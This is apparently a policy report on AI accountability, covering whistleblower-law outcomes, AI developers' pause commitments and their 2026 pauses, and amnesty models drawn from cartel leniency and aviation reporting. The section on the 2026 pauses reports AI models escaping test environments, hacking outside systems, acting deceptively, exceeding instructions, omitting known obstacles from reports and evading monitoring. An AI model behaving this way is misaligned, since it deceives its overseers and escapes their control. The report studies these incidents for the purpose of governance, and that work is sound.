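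*Unfulfilled Expectations*, a study by law professor Richard Moberly, examined more than 700 decisions from the early years of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. It reports that 491 employees complained to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the Labor Department agency that investigates retaliation. OSHA decided 361 of these complaints and upheld 13, or 3.6%. Employees won 6 of the 93 appeals that the department's judges decided.

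Many of the complaints may have been weak, and employers may have settled the strongest ones. If settlements count as successes, employees succeeded in about 17% of the cases that finished at OSHA and 36% of those that finished on appeal. Moberly could not tell how good these settlements were because the department would not release the amounts.

His stronger evidence is that most employees lost for reasons unrelated to whether their employer had retaliated. This was true of two-thirds of OSHA's rejections and 95% of the judges'. Employees had missed the 90-day deadline, worked for a private contractor or subsidiary that the law did not seem to cover, or reported the wrong kind of fraud. When the judges considered whether retaliation had occurred, employees won more than half the time, though only a handful of cases got that far. OSHA found for employees in 11% of such cases, and Moberly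 thinks it demanded too much proof.

The investigations were often poor. The Labor Department's inspector general found that about 80% of those in the year to October 2009 missed at least one essential element, according to Safety+Health's *OIG report criticizes OSHA's whistleblower program*. By June 2010, the department had upheld 25 Sarbanes-Oxley complaints and dismissed 1,066, by the Center for Public Integrity's (2010) count. Congress extended the filing deadline to 180 days that year and made clear that the law covered many subsidiaries.

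Employees did not win more often afterwards. The next table totals the outcomes OSHA published for financial years 2018 to 2023 under Sarbanes-Oxley and the aviation and nuclear power laws.

| Outcome | Sarbanes-Oxley | Aviation | Nuclear power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upheld | 9 (1%) | 13 (3%) | 2 (1%) |
| Settled | 156 (19%) | 81 (17%) | 43 (27%) |
| Dismissed | 466 (58%) | 330 (68%) | 91 (57%) |
| Withdrawn or moved to court | 172 (21%) | 60 (12%) | 23 (14%) |
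| Total | 803 | 484 | 159 |

OSHA upheld 1.9% of Sarbanes-Oxley complaints in these years, about half the rate Moberly found. Both figures exclude cases that settled, moved to court or were withdrawn. An employee is now about seventeen times as likely to settle as to win a ruling. The law may still help employees bargain, since an employer might pay to avoid a hearing it would probably win.

OSHA may soon have less capacity. JD Supra describes a budget proposal for 2027 that would leave the agency with 76 whistleblower staff, about two-thirds of the current number, to handle complaints under the general workplace safety law. The proposed federal AI law would also send dismissed employees to the Labor Department first, so they would depend on whoever took over OSHA's other whistleblower work.

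### Aviation and nuclear power

Reports in aviation and nuclear power are closer to AI warnings than fraud reports are, because they often concern hazards. A mechanic might report that an airline skipped an inspection, or a technician that a reactor's backup pump doesn't work. Yet people who report hazards don't seem to fare much better than those who report fraud. In Moberly's comparison, which covered the financial years 2003 to 2005, OSHA upheld 19 of 194 aviation complaints (9.8%) and 4 of 140 nuclear ones (2.9%). Calculated the same way, the rates for 2018 to 2023 were 3.8% and 2.2%.

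New nuclear whistleblower complaints fell from 31 in 2018 to 13 in 2023. Plants may have become safer or treated their staff better, or workers may have stopped expecting help. The statistics don't distinguish between these explanations or record how many hazards the reports uncovered.

Unlike AI, these industries have US regulators that can deal with the hazard itself. While the Labor Department considers whether an airline punished its mechanic, the Federal Aviation Administration can examine the aircraft, so the aircraft may be repaired even if the mechanic loses her case. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission accepts safety complaints directly and keeps inspectors at every operating nuclear plant. Both agencies have detailed technical rules, so a hazard is often also a violation, and an inspector can check the report against a written standard.

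### Two Supreme Court cases

*Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018) narrowed the group that Dodd-Frank protects. Paul Somers, a vice-president at a company that owns data centres, told senior managers about suspected violations of securities law, and the company dismissed him. Dodd-Frank would have let him go straight to court and claim double back pay, but he had never contacted the SEC. The Supreme Court ruled 9–0 that the Act's ban on retaliation does not cover someone who hasn't reported to the SEC (SCOTUSblog, *Digital Realty Trust, Inc. v. Somers*).

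Somers might have used Sarbanes-Oxley, which does protect internal reports, but Jackson & Campbell's *Court Reads Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Law Narrowly, Excludes Internal Whistleblower* notes that he had not sought its protection. Sarbanes-Oxley would have required him to go through the Labor Department first. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Interprets Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Protections* (2018) explains that the justices rejected a broader reading of Dodd-Frank that would have covered internal reporters.

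The ruling works against the SEC's rules. The agency may pay more to people who report internally, but anyone who reports only internally has no protection under Dodd-Frank. A cautious employee will contact the SEC before speaking to her manager, which companies say they want to avoid. An AI law that protected internal and external reports equally would avoid this problem.

The second case, brought by Trevor Murray, concerns what an employee must prove. Murray wrote research on mortgage-backed securities for the Swiss bank UBS, and SEC rules required him to work independently of its traders. In December 2011 and January 2012 he told a supervisor that two traders were pressing him to support their business strategies. UBS dismissed him about a month later. A jury awarded him $903,300. In 2022 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, threw out the verdict because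 the jury had not considered whether UBS acted with "retaliatory intent".

In *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that an employee must show that the report contributed to the dismissal, but need not show that the employer meant to retaliate. This matters because few managers write down their motives, and some sincerely believe they are acting for other reasons. A manager who moves a whistleblower to a worse job because he thinks she would be happier there after making her report may still have broken the law.

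Murray then lost again on a different point. The trial judge had told jurors to ask whether his report "tended to affect in any way" the decision to dismiss him. In *Murray v. UBS Sec., LLC* (2025), the Second Circuit held by two votes to one that this instruction was too broad, because a report must cause the dismissal or help to cause it. For example, an employee's past report of fraud might lead a company to consult its lawyers before dismissing her, but play no part in the decision to dismiss her.

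Courts in other parts of the country have used the broader wording, so similar employees may face different tests. Murray asked the Supreme Court to settle the matter, while UBS urged it to let the ruling stand or set an even stricter test, according to Claims Journal's *Supreme Court Declines Bid to Revive UBS Whistleblower’s Jury Award* (2025). The justices refused to hear the case in November 2025, which left Murray without compensation nearly fourteen years after his dismissal. UBS did not have to pay the award or his legal bills, which were $1.77 million according to Insurance Journal (2025).

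SCOTUSblog's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* notes that the disputed provision, which comes from the aviation law, governs whistleblower claims in many industries. The federal AI bill also borrows from it, so an AI researcher in New York might have to meet the Second Circuit's stricter test.

### Britain and the European Union

Britain's 1998 Act is harder for a dismissed employee to satisfy than either version of the American test. A tribunal must find that the disclosure was the only or main reason for the dismissal, so an employer with a second plausible reason has a good chance of winning. If a researcher reports a danger and also misses several deadlines, the case may depend on which mattered more to her manager.

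Regulators can sometimes act where a tribunal cannot. In 2016 Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, tried to identify the author of an anonymous letter about one of the bank's senior recruits. Britain's financial regulators fined him £642,430 in 2018, and Barclays cut his bonus, but he kept his job. The regulators could punish him personally because they already had authority over senior bankers. No British regulator has similar authority over the head of an AI company.

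The EU Directive is too new to have a comparable record. Member states had until December 2021 to write it into national law, and most were late. In March 2025 the EU's Court of Justice fined five of them, including Germany, which was ordered to pay €34 million. A 2024 European Commission review found that national laws still fell short in important areas, including protection against retaliation. The Directive gives AI researchers useful legal rights, but it is hard to say how often those rights would save someone's job.

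### What applies to a small industry with large shareholdings

Employees probably have a greater advantage over outsiders in detecting problems at AI companies than at the companies in Dyck and colleagues' study. Short sellers and auditors can study a listed company's accounts, but few outsiders can examine an unreleased model. Moberly's findings about deadlines and definitions should also apply to AI whistleblower laws, because a frightened employee can misread an AI statute as easily as a financial one.

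The evidence on shares applies poorly to AI researchers. Dyck and colleagues tested whether employees with larger stock options behaved more like investors with a reason to expose fraud, and accounting for this did not change their results. But they treated an average of more than $6,699 per employee as a large holding, and some AI researchers own shares worth millions. In the study, share prices fell by about 20% around the time of an exposure. A similar fall would cost a researcher with $4 million in shares $800,000, even if the company never found out who reported it. She might therefore prefer to sell first, but trading on secret information about a listed company is a crime.

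The small number of frontier AI developers could make retaliation worse or milder. Many of the employees in Dyck and colleagues' study had to move to another industry, and an AI researcher may have to do the same if three or four frontier developers refuse to hire them. But those developers compete fiercely for skilled people, and Anthropic employs two of the former OpenAI staff who signed the 2024 Right to Warn letter.

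Anonymity is harder to keep in a field as small as AI. In a bank with thousands of traders, a detailed tip may point to several hundred people. If only eight engineers have seen a particular test result, the company can guess who reported it even if no one breaches confidentiality. An AI agency could give its informants some cover by asking every developer for the same kind of test result at once, but it would need the legal power to demand the records.

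## What happened when AI developers paused or promised to?

OpenAI promised in 2018 to stop competing under certain conditions, and Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause training if its safeguards fell behind. By spring 2026, OpenAI had published new principles that left out its promise, and Anthropic had dropped its own. Both companies still paused some of their work later that year, for periods they chose themselves.

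### OpenAI's promise to stop and assist

In its charter, OpenAI promises to leave the race and help a careful rival that is close to building artificial general intelligence. It suggests "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger and leaves the details to case-by-case agreements.

OpenAI decides whether anyone has met the trigger, even though it sounds precise. If a rival announced that it had a 60% chance of success within two years, OpenAI could reply that the real figure is 40%, that the rival is careless, or that OpenAI itself is closer. The last reply is possible because the clause applies only if the other project is about to get there "before we do". When the leading companies are a few months apart, each can believe it is ahead.

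OpenAI has never announced that it was invoking the clause. It probably came closest to joining forces with a rival in November 2023, when its board dismissed Sam Altman and, according to press reports, asked Anthropic about a merger. Anthropic declined, and Altman returned within days.

Earlier that year, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* had still listed the clause, along with a cap on shareholders' returns, among the features meant to give the company good incentives. OpenAI removed the cap when it restructured in 2025. It also removed the word "safely" from its mission statement, according to *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026). In April 2026 it published new principles that don't mention stepping aside for a rival, as index.vn notes in *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*. The old charter was still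 on OpenAI's website that June, so the company had not formally withdrawn the promise.

### Anthropic's pause commitment

Anthropic's promise to pause depended on its own safeguards. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, defined AI Safety Levels, which specified the protections the company needed for each level of dangerous capability. A model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon, for instance, would need strong defences against theft and misuse. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy, which said that the system "implicitly" required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work could not keep up. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still called the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially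 catastrophic models without adequate protection.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February and dropped that commitment. Transformer reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The policy instead contains recommendations for the whole industry, a "Frontier Safety Roadmap" and regular "Risk Reports", with rules for external review. An appendix covers commitments related to competitors.

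When it announced the change, Anthropic (2026) wrote that two years of experience had shown the policy's benefits and shortcomings, and that the new version would make its decisions more transparent. According to the company's own review, as described in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the old policy had led Anthropic to build stronger safeguards and had encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write similar frameworks, an idea that California and New York later put into law. But it had not produced agreement about how dangerous particular models were, especially in biology, and governments had moved slowly. Anthropic also saw little point in stopping while everyone else carried on, the same problem that arises in the race models when one developer stops alone.

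Critics mainly complain that people had relied on the promise. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a LessWrong post that defends the change, concedes that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had committed to pause. A commenter on the post replied that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the company was committed to this. They had contrasted the policy with vaguer assurances and urged him to hold the company to it. Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic is "basically giving up on hard commitments" and will rely on arguments that seem reasonable to the company.

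Anthropic at least changed the policy openly, and the race models support its claim that one company's pause may achieve little. But rivals were already racing when it made the promise in 2023. Nobody outside the company could enforce the old policy or veto its removal, and Anthropic seems never to have announced a pause under it. The policy had reached version 3.4 by July 2026.

### The pauses of 2026

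After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then examined each job before letting it restart.

On 7 August OpenAI concluded that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the Critical level for hacking ability. Critical is the top level in the Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for managing dangerous capabilities. OpenAI paused parts of its work on Astra. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called this possibly the first public case of a frontier developer slowing a model specifically over hacking risks. On 18 August OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement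 learning on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and learns to do whatever earns a high score. OpenAI's largest planned run was also on hold, but smaller ones continued.

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that the Preparedness Framework had committed OpenAI to pause at the Critical level. The August slowdown is therefore the best example so far of a developer doing roughly what it had promised. But OpenAI was rewriting the framework at the time, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It restarted the large run on 28 August and began releasing Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after slowing it down.

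Anthropic initially said that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), published on 19 August. On 31 August, Anthropic disclosed that it had halted external hacking evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. Its own models had broken into outside organisations' systems during tests.

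OpenAI's second pause was broader but shorter. On 20 September a research model exploited a configuration error and reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and had teams of AI agents try to break out of its closed environments. The agents found weaknesses in almost every service that still had some internet connection, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying it resumed on 1 October. OpenAI did not announce this until 23 October. Its models now train on stored copies of web pages and simulated websites, according to the Greek news site InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026).

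During that pause, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had scrapped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026), OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the company did so because the model was more deceptive than its predecessors and more likely to exceed its instructions in pursuit of a task.

GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November, so the cancellation left a gap of only a few weeks. The new model performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz also highlights OpenAI's finding that the new model was better at evading monitoring in some tests. It is unclear whether customers got a safer model than the one they already had.

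| What stopped | For how long | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: frontier models using code or internet tools in research clusters (July) | Varied by job | Resumed in stages |
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on its latest models for release (summer) | Two weeks | Resumed |
| OpenAI: largest planned reinforcement-learning run (summer) | Until 28 August | Resumed |
| Anthropic: external hacking evaluations and riskier training environments (summer) | Several weeks for the training environments | Extent of restart unclear |
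| OpenAI: training and internal use of its most capable models (September) | 11 days | Resumed without live internet access |
| OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | Cancelled | Replaced by GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Anthropic: pretraining of its next model (November) | At least six weeks | Still on hold |

No outside body is known to have approved any of the restarts. METR and Redwood Research came closest to checking the repairs. In a pilot review published on 22 October, they described several new weaknesses inside OpenAI, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI told the two groups it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

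Neither company had announced a general halt by late November. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that staff at both were discussing whether to keep future models inside the laboratory or stop training more advanced ones.

### What the pauses cost

OpenAI wrote in August that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". By December it was also saying that its pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). OpenAI gave no monetary figure for either. It did estimate that monitoring, which continues after a pause ends, needs roughly 20% as much computing power as the model use it covers, so a job that runs models on 1,000 chips would need about 200 more for monitoring.

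The published financial results show no obvious damage. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, up 45% from the second, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). That is more than its revenue for the first half of the year, which was $16.3 billion according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). Growth had slowed, but Mowshowitz attributes this mainly to customers' disappointment with several Claude models. He adds that Anthropic struggled relative to OpenAI, which had announced more extensive pauses that quarter.

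Fundraising did not obviously suffer either. Anthropic told investors about a delay of more than a month and still carried out its record share sale. Neither company seems to have reported losing users or staff because of a pause. But these results can't show how much faster the companies would have grown without pausing, and some harms have not had time to appear. Anthropic's pretraining delay will affect customers only when its next model arrives late. OpenAI, meanwhile, released GPT-6.2 Astra in the same month that Anthropic announced the delay.

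### Why a long pause would be different

The companies that paused were among the leaders, and demand for their products was growing quickly. They kept selling their existing models and continued much of their research. A company with a lead of several months can pause for six weeks and stay ahead, but it would probably lose that lead if it stopped for a year.

A developer's bills also continue during a pause. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's total commitments to suppliers of computing power at roughly $800 billion. Anthropic expected to pay SpaceXAI alone about $3.1 billion a month once all the agreed capacity was ready, which it expected in December 2026. Its third-quarter revenue averaged $5.6 billion a month. If a long pause let rivals overtake it and halved that revenue to $2.8 billion, its revenue would no longer cover the SpaceXAI payments. Anthropic had $131 billion in hand before its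 share sale, so it would not run out of money immediately. It could also resell some of the capacity, though the most eager buyers might be its rivals.

Anthropic's prospectus describes the same weakness without discussing a pause. The company's revenue depends on how much customers use its models, while many of its infrastructure costs are fixed. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that the prospectus warns slower growth could therefore strain the company's finances and increase the risk of default.

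The two stops at OpenAI also dealt largely with problems that engineers knew how to work on, such as leaky test environments. A pause to make superintelligence safe would have no obvious end date, since Anthropic's head of alignment science said in September that the company did not yet have a plan for making it safe. Investors and staff might not wait indefinitely for a scientific discovery, even if they would wait eleven days for a security repair.

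### May directors give up profit for safety?

American company law gives directors more freedom to sacrifice profit than many people assume. Under the business judgment rule, courts presume that directors made an informed decision in good faith and honestly believed it would benefit the company. A shareholder who sues because a decision seems foolish will usually lose, unless the directors had a conflict of interest or didn't inform themselves properly. In 1968, an Illinois court rejected a claim by a shareholder in the Chicago Cubs baseball team, who sued because its president refused to install lights for night games, reportedly out of concern for the neighbourhood. The court reasoned partly that a worse neighbourhood might eventually hurt the team too.

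The directors of an AI company could defend a pause in the same way, arguing that a disaster would bring lawsuits, drive away customers and provoke harsh regulation. Shareholders could also sue them for ignoring safety. In 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court allowed a shareholder to sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people, because the board had allegedly made no effort to set up a system for overseeing food safety.

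Directors have less legal freedom to give up profit when they expect no benefit to the company. In 2010 a Delaware judge ruled that the people who controlled Craigslist, a classified advertising site, could not run a for-profit company purely for its users at the expense of shareholders' financial interests. Directors might face the same problem if their company permanently left the AI race in order to protect humanity.

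Anthropic and OpenAI have more room to pause because both are public benefit corporations. Their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of others the company affects and a public purpose stated in its founding documents. Anthropic's purpose includes the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI", according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). Delaware law protects any informed and disinterested decision about this balance that a person of sound judgement could approve, whether directors choose to pause or not. Members of the public who fear the next model cannot sue over the balance, because only shareholders with a large enough stake can.

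OpenAI's directors face a stricter rule. As a condition of allowing the company's restructuring in October 2025, Delaware's attorney general required directors to consider only its mission when deciding questions of safety and security. A safety committee may also halt the release of a model. Directors therefore can't argue that shareholders' profits forced the company to continue, but they could still claim that its mission requires it to stay in the lead.

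Angry investors would also find it hard to replace Anthropic's leaders. Mowshowitz reports that the founders will largely control the company through a special class of shares. Together with employees, they can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic set up to help choose its directors. The founders could use this power to keep a pause going, or to end one that the trust wanted to continue.

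Share-offering documents also give directors some protection, because investors who knew that safety might delay a product cannot easily claim that the company misled them. Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* counts 93 pages of risks in the 335-page document, and reports a warning that models might develop too quickly for the company to put adequate safety measures in place. NDTV Profit adds that Anthropic regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release and cannot guarantee that it will get them right.

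The prospectus says much less about giving up money for safety. Mowshowitz thinks it plays down Anthropic's willingness to do so, and he reads it as ruling out a slowdown by Anthropic alone. He also reports that Anthropic's core business plan is recursive self-improvement and that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. The prospectus therefore warned investors of short delays but gave them little reason to expect a long one. Axios suggested before the filing that some investors might pay less for shares in a public benefit corporation. If so, promises to put safety first would make raising money more expensive, although the size of Anthropic's share sale gives no sign of this so far.

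### Returning without outside approval

AI companies have not yet needed help to return from a pause. OpenAI kept its customers, staff and computing power during its pause, and restarted when it considered its repairs sufficient. In aviation, a regulator can decide when to restart. The US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019 after two fatal crashes, and allowed it to carry passengers again in November 2020 after reviewing the redesign.

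OpenAI has since made its own procedure more formal. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published three days before training resumed, says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument, like those nuclear operators prepare, that the remaining risk is acceptable. OpenAI calls that an aspiration, and it wrote the guidelines itself. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before release. An internal advisory group may examine the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them.

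Jackson credits OpenAI for scrapping GPT-6.1 Astra but argues that a private company should not decide whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public. But a company may be less willing to pause if it then needs someone else's permission to restart. A regulator could avoid penalising caution by requiring the same approval of every developer whose model reaches a certain level of capability, whether or not that developer has paused.

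OpenAI proposed something similar around the beginning of December. InfoCom reports that under the plan, companies would have to show that their safeguards were adequate whenever a model was about to cross an agreed capability threshold. The proposal does not specify who would enforce the thresholds or what governments would do. OpenAI wants to base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, but its published scores come from its internal code and outsiders cannot verify them.

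## Can an amnesty persuade companies to disclose dangerous conduct?

An amnesty can persuade a company to confess if the company thinks the truth will probably come out anyway. American competition law has relied on this since 1993, when the Justice Department began guaranteeing that the first member of a price-fixing cartel to confess could escape prosecution. Aviation has a milder version that spares pilots a penalty if they promptly report an honest mistake. AI developers have no comparable offer, and critics have already used the developers' own public warnings against them in court.

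### How cartel leniency works

A cartel is a group of competitors that secretly agree on prices or divide up customers. Every member knows about the crime, so any of them can report the others. The Justice Department began offering leniency in 1978, but only about one company a year applied. Officials decided each case as they saw fit, so a lawyer could not tell a client whether a confession would lead to leniency or an indictment.

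The 1993 reform made leniency automatic for a qualifying company that confessed before any investigation had begun, and possible for one that confessed later. In the automatic cases, it also protected directors and employees who admitted their part and cooperated. That protection is a strong incentive because individuals can go to prison for price-fixing, now for up to ten years. Applications rose to more than one a month.

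Only one company in each cartel can qualify for leniency. Under the 1993 terms, it had to promptly stop taking part once it discovered the activity, confess fully, cooperate throughout the investigation and repay victims where possible. It also must not have forced others to join or clearly been the ringleader. Since 2022, applicants have had to report promptly after discovering the crime and improve their internal controls. Companies that confess later can at best negotiate a smaller fine. In 1999, the French company Rhône-Poulenc received leniency for helping to expose a vitamin cartel, while its partners Hoffmann-La Roche and BASF paid fines of $500 million and $225 million.

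A company granted leniency still owes damages to the customers it overcharged. They can normally sue for three times their losses, and a court can make one member pay for the whole cartel. Suppose three companies each overcharge their customers by $30 million. The customers could claim $270 million, and a member that refused to settle might have to pay whatever the others had not paid. Since 2004, a company that has leniency and helps the customers' lawyers has owed only the actual damage from its own sales, which in this example is $30 million.

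In a 2011 report, the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit body, compared the six years before this change with the six years after. It found that the number of applications had barely changed, but nearly twice as many of the successful ones revealed cartels the department had not known about. Lower damages may therefore matter most to companies that nobody yet suspects.

### Did leniency reduce the number of cartels?

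Because undetected cartels can't be counted, *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, by the economist Nathan Miller (2009), studies when the Justice Department discovered cartels. If leniency makes cartels easier to detect, discoveries should jump soon after the reform. If it also deters companies from forming cartels, discoveries should later fall below their original level, because there are fewer cartels to find.

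Miller counted the cartels that the department charged between 1985 and 2005 and found both the jump and the fall. Using a mathematical model in which cartels form, collapse or get caught, he estimated from these counts that leniency had raised the detection rate by 62% and lowered the formation rate by 59%. If the department had previously caught 10 of every 100 cartels in a given period, for example, it would now catch about 16.

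These estimates rest on one reform in one country. Fines also rose during the 1990s, and the department paid more attention to international cartels, so leniency may not explain all of the change. A later fall in discoveries could also mean that the surviving cartels had learned to hide better. In a laboratory experiment by Maria Bigoni and colleagues (2012), leniency deterred players from forming cartels but made those that still formed more stable.

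Applications for leniency more than halved between 2015 and 2021 across the authorities tracked by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries. Some of the fall may be a sign of success, if fewer cartels exist. Competition lawyers often blame the growth of private claims, especially in Europe, and the expense of confessing separately in many countries. The truck maker MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion by exposing a European cartel, but truck buyers then sued it in several countries.

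### Stolt-Nielsen: an amnesty withdrawn

The case of Stolt-Nielsen, a shipping company that carried liquid chemicals, shows how much an amnesty depends on its wording. Early in 2002, the company's general counsel raised concerns that it was colluding with rivals, and he later resigned. That November, after the Wall Street Journal reported on the allegations, the company's lawyers approached the Justice Department.

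In January 2003 the department promised not to prosecute Stolt-Nielsen. The company stated in the agreement that it had taken "prompt and effective action" to end its part in the cartel after discovering it. The evidence it supplied helped convict two rivals, Odfjell and Jo Tankers, which paid fines totalling $62 million.

The department then came to believe that a Stolt-Nielsen executive had kept colluding for months after the general counsel's warning. In March 2004, after Stolt-Nielsen had handed over the evidence of its own guilt, the department withdrew the amnesty, which it had never done to any company before.

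The company sued, and in January 2005 a federal judge in Philadelphia barred the department from indicting it. An appeals court reversed that decision in March 2006. It ruled that a judge could not stop prosecutors from bringing charges, although the company could use the agreement as a defence once charged. The department indicted Stolt-Nielsen that September. In November 2007, after a full hearing, another judge found that the company had kept its side of the agreement and dismissed the charges. The department did not appeal.

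The courts thus enforced the promise, but they did so nearly five years after the department made it, and only after the company had been indicted. In 2008 the department rewrote its standard agreement to make the conditions clearer. It also required applicants to give up any right to challenge a withdrawal in court before being indicted. A careful company could now better predict whether it would lose its amnesty, but it could do less to prevent the damage of an indictment if officials disagreed that it had kept to the agreement.

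"Prompt and effective action" would be even harder to define in AI. Suppose a developer reports that its agents escaped from a test and fixes the weakness they used, but two months later another model escapes through a different weakness. The developer could say that it ended the conduct it reported, while an official could reply that the developer never regained control of its models.

### Reporting mistakes in aviation

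The Aviation Safety Reporting System grew out of a crash that a shared warning might have prevented. In December 1974, an airliner approaching Washington flew into a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same mistake. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach other airlines.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in 1975, but many pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 the FAA therefore asked NASA to collect the reports instead. NASA does aviation research and cannot punish pilots.

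Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can all send reports. NASA's analysts read them, look for hazards and remove names before adding them to a public database. They return a dated slip to the sender, who can later use it to prove that the report arrived in time. If the FAA learns of the mistake in some other way, it can still record a violation, but it waives the fine or suspension on these conditions:

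- The person sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of becoming aware of it.
- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve an accident or a crime, or show that the person was unfit for the job.
- The FAA had not found the person guilty of another violation in the previous five years.

FAA rules also forbid the agency to use the reports themselves as evidence for a penalty, unless they concern accidents or crimes. NASA passes those reports to the authorities with the names attached.

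The system receives roughly 100,000 reports a year and has received about two million since it began. NASA says it has never revealed a reporter's identity. The reports are a good source of warnings, but NASA cautions that they are a poor measure of how often things go wrong. Reporting is voluntary, and a pilot has more reason to report a mistake that a controller has probably noticed. Two members of the same crew may report the same event, and NASA does not check most accounts. If reports about a runway double, the runway may have become more dangerous, or pilots may have heard that others were reporting it.

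Because this system protects individuals, the FAA runs a separate voluntary disclosure programme for companies. An airline can avoid a fine if it reports an inadvertent violation before the FAA discovers it, stops the violation immediately and agrees to a lasting repair. In March 2007 Southwest Airlines used the programme to disclose that it had flown 46 aircraft without mandatory checks for cracks. It then kept flying them for another week, on more than 1,400 flights, while an FAA supervisor knew and did not intervene. The disclosure worked as an amnesty until two FAA inspectors checked whether the airline had done what it promised and exposed the continued flights. Southwest agreed to pay $7.5 million in 2009.

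### When is it cheaper to confess?

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer has had a serious incident that nobody outside the company knows about. If the developer hides it, there is a 20% chance that it will be discovered and cost the developer 100, made up of 70 in government penalties and 30 in compensation to victims. Hiding the incident therefore costs 20 on average. If the developer discloses it under an amnesty, the government waives the 70, but the victims can still claim their 30. Since 30 is more than 20, the developer hides the incident.

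Now suppose that a new law protects employees who report dangers, and the chance of discovery rises to 50%. The developer would lose 50 on average by hiding the danger and still only 30 by disclosing it, so it discloses. It would do so at any chance of discovery above 30%. Without the amnesty, it would lose the full 100 by disclosing, so it would stay silent even with a 50% chance of being caught. In this example, the developer discloses only when both policies are in place.

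Disclosure is less attractive if the developer doubts that the government will honour the amnesty. A 10% chance that the government will withdraw it, as it did with Stolt-Nielsen, raises the expected loss from disclosure from 30 to 37. If the chance of discovery is 50%, the developer will hide the incident when it thinks the chance of withdrawal is above about 29%.

Much of the risk of discovery in a cartel comes from other members, who might report it. A developer whose own model escapes has no accomplices, so cartel leniency loses its main source of pressure when applied to AI. Employees, outside evaluators and victims can replace some of that pressure. But a company might respond to protections for insiders by telling fewer employees about an incident or putting less in writing, so those protections would raise the chance of discovery by less than expected.

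Developers sometimes disclose without an amnesty. Lau and colleagues record that on 30 July 2026 Anthropic revealed that its models had hacked three companies during security tests. Anthropic said this happened because a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Nine days earlier, OpenAI had taken responsibility for the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic may have thought such incidents were now likely to come out, or that the public should know.

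Government penalties are also smaller for AI companies than for cartels. If they made up only 1 of the 100 that disclosure costs a company, an amnesty would barely reduce the total. SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is trivial for a company with billions in monthly revenue. Lawmakers would have to raise the penalties before an amnesty could be valuable to such a company.

### What AI developers must report now

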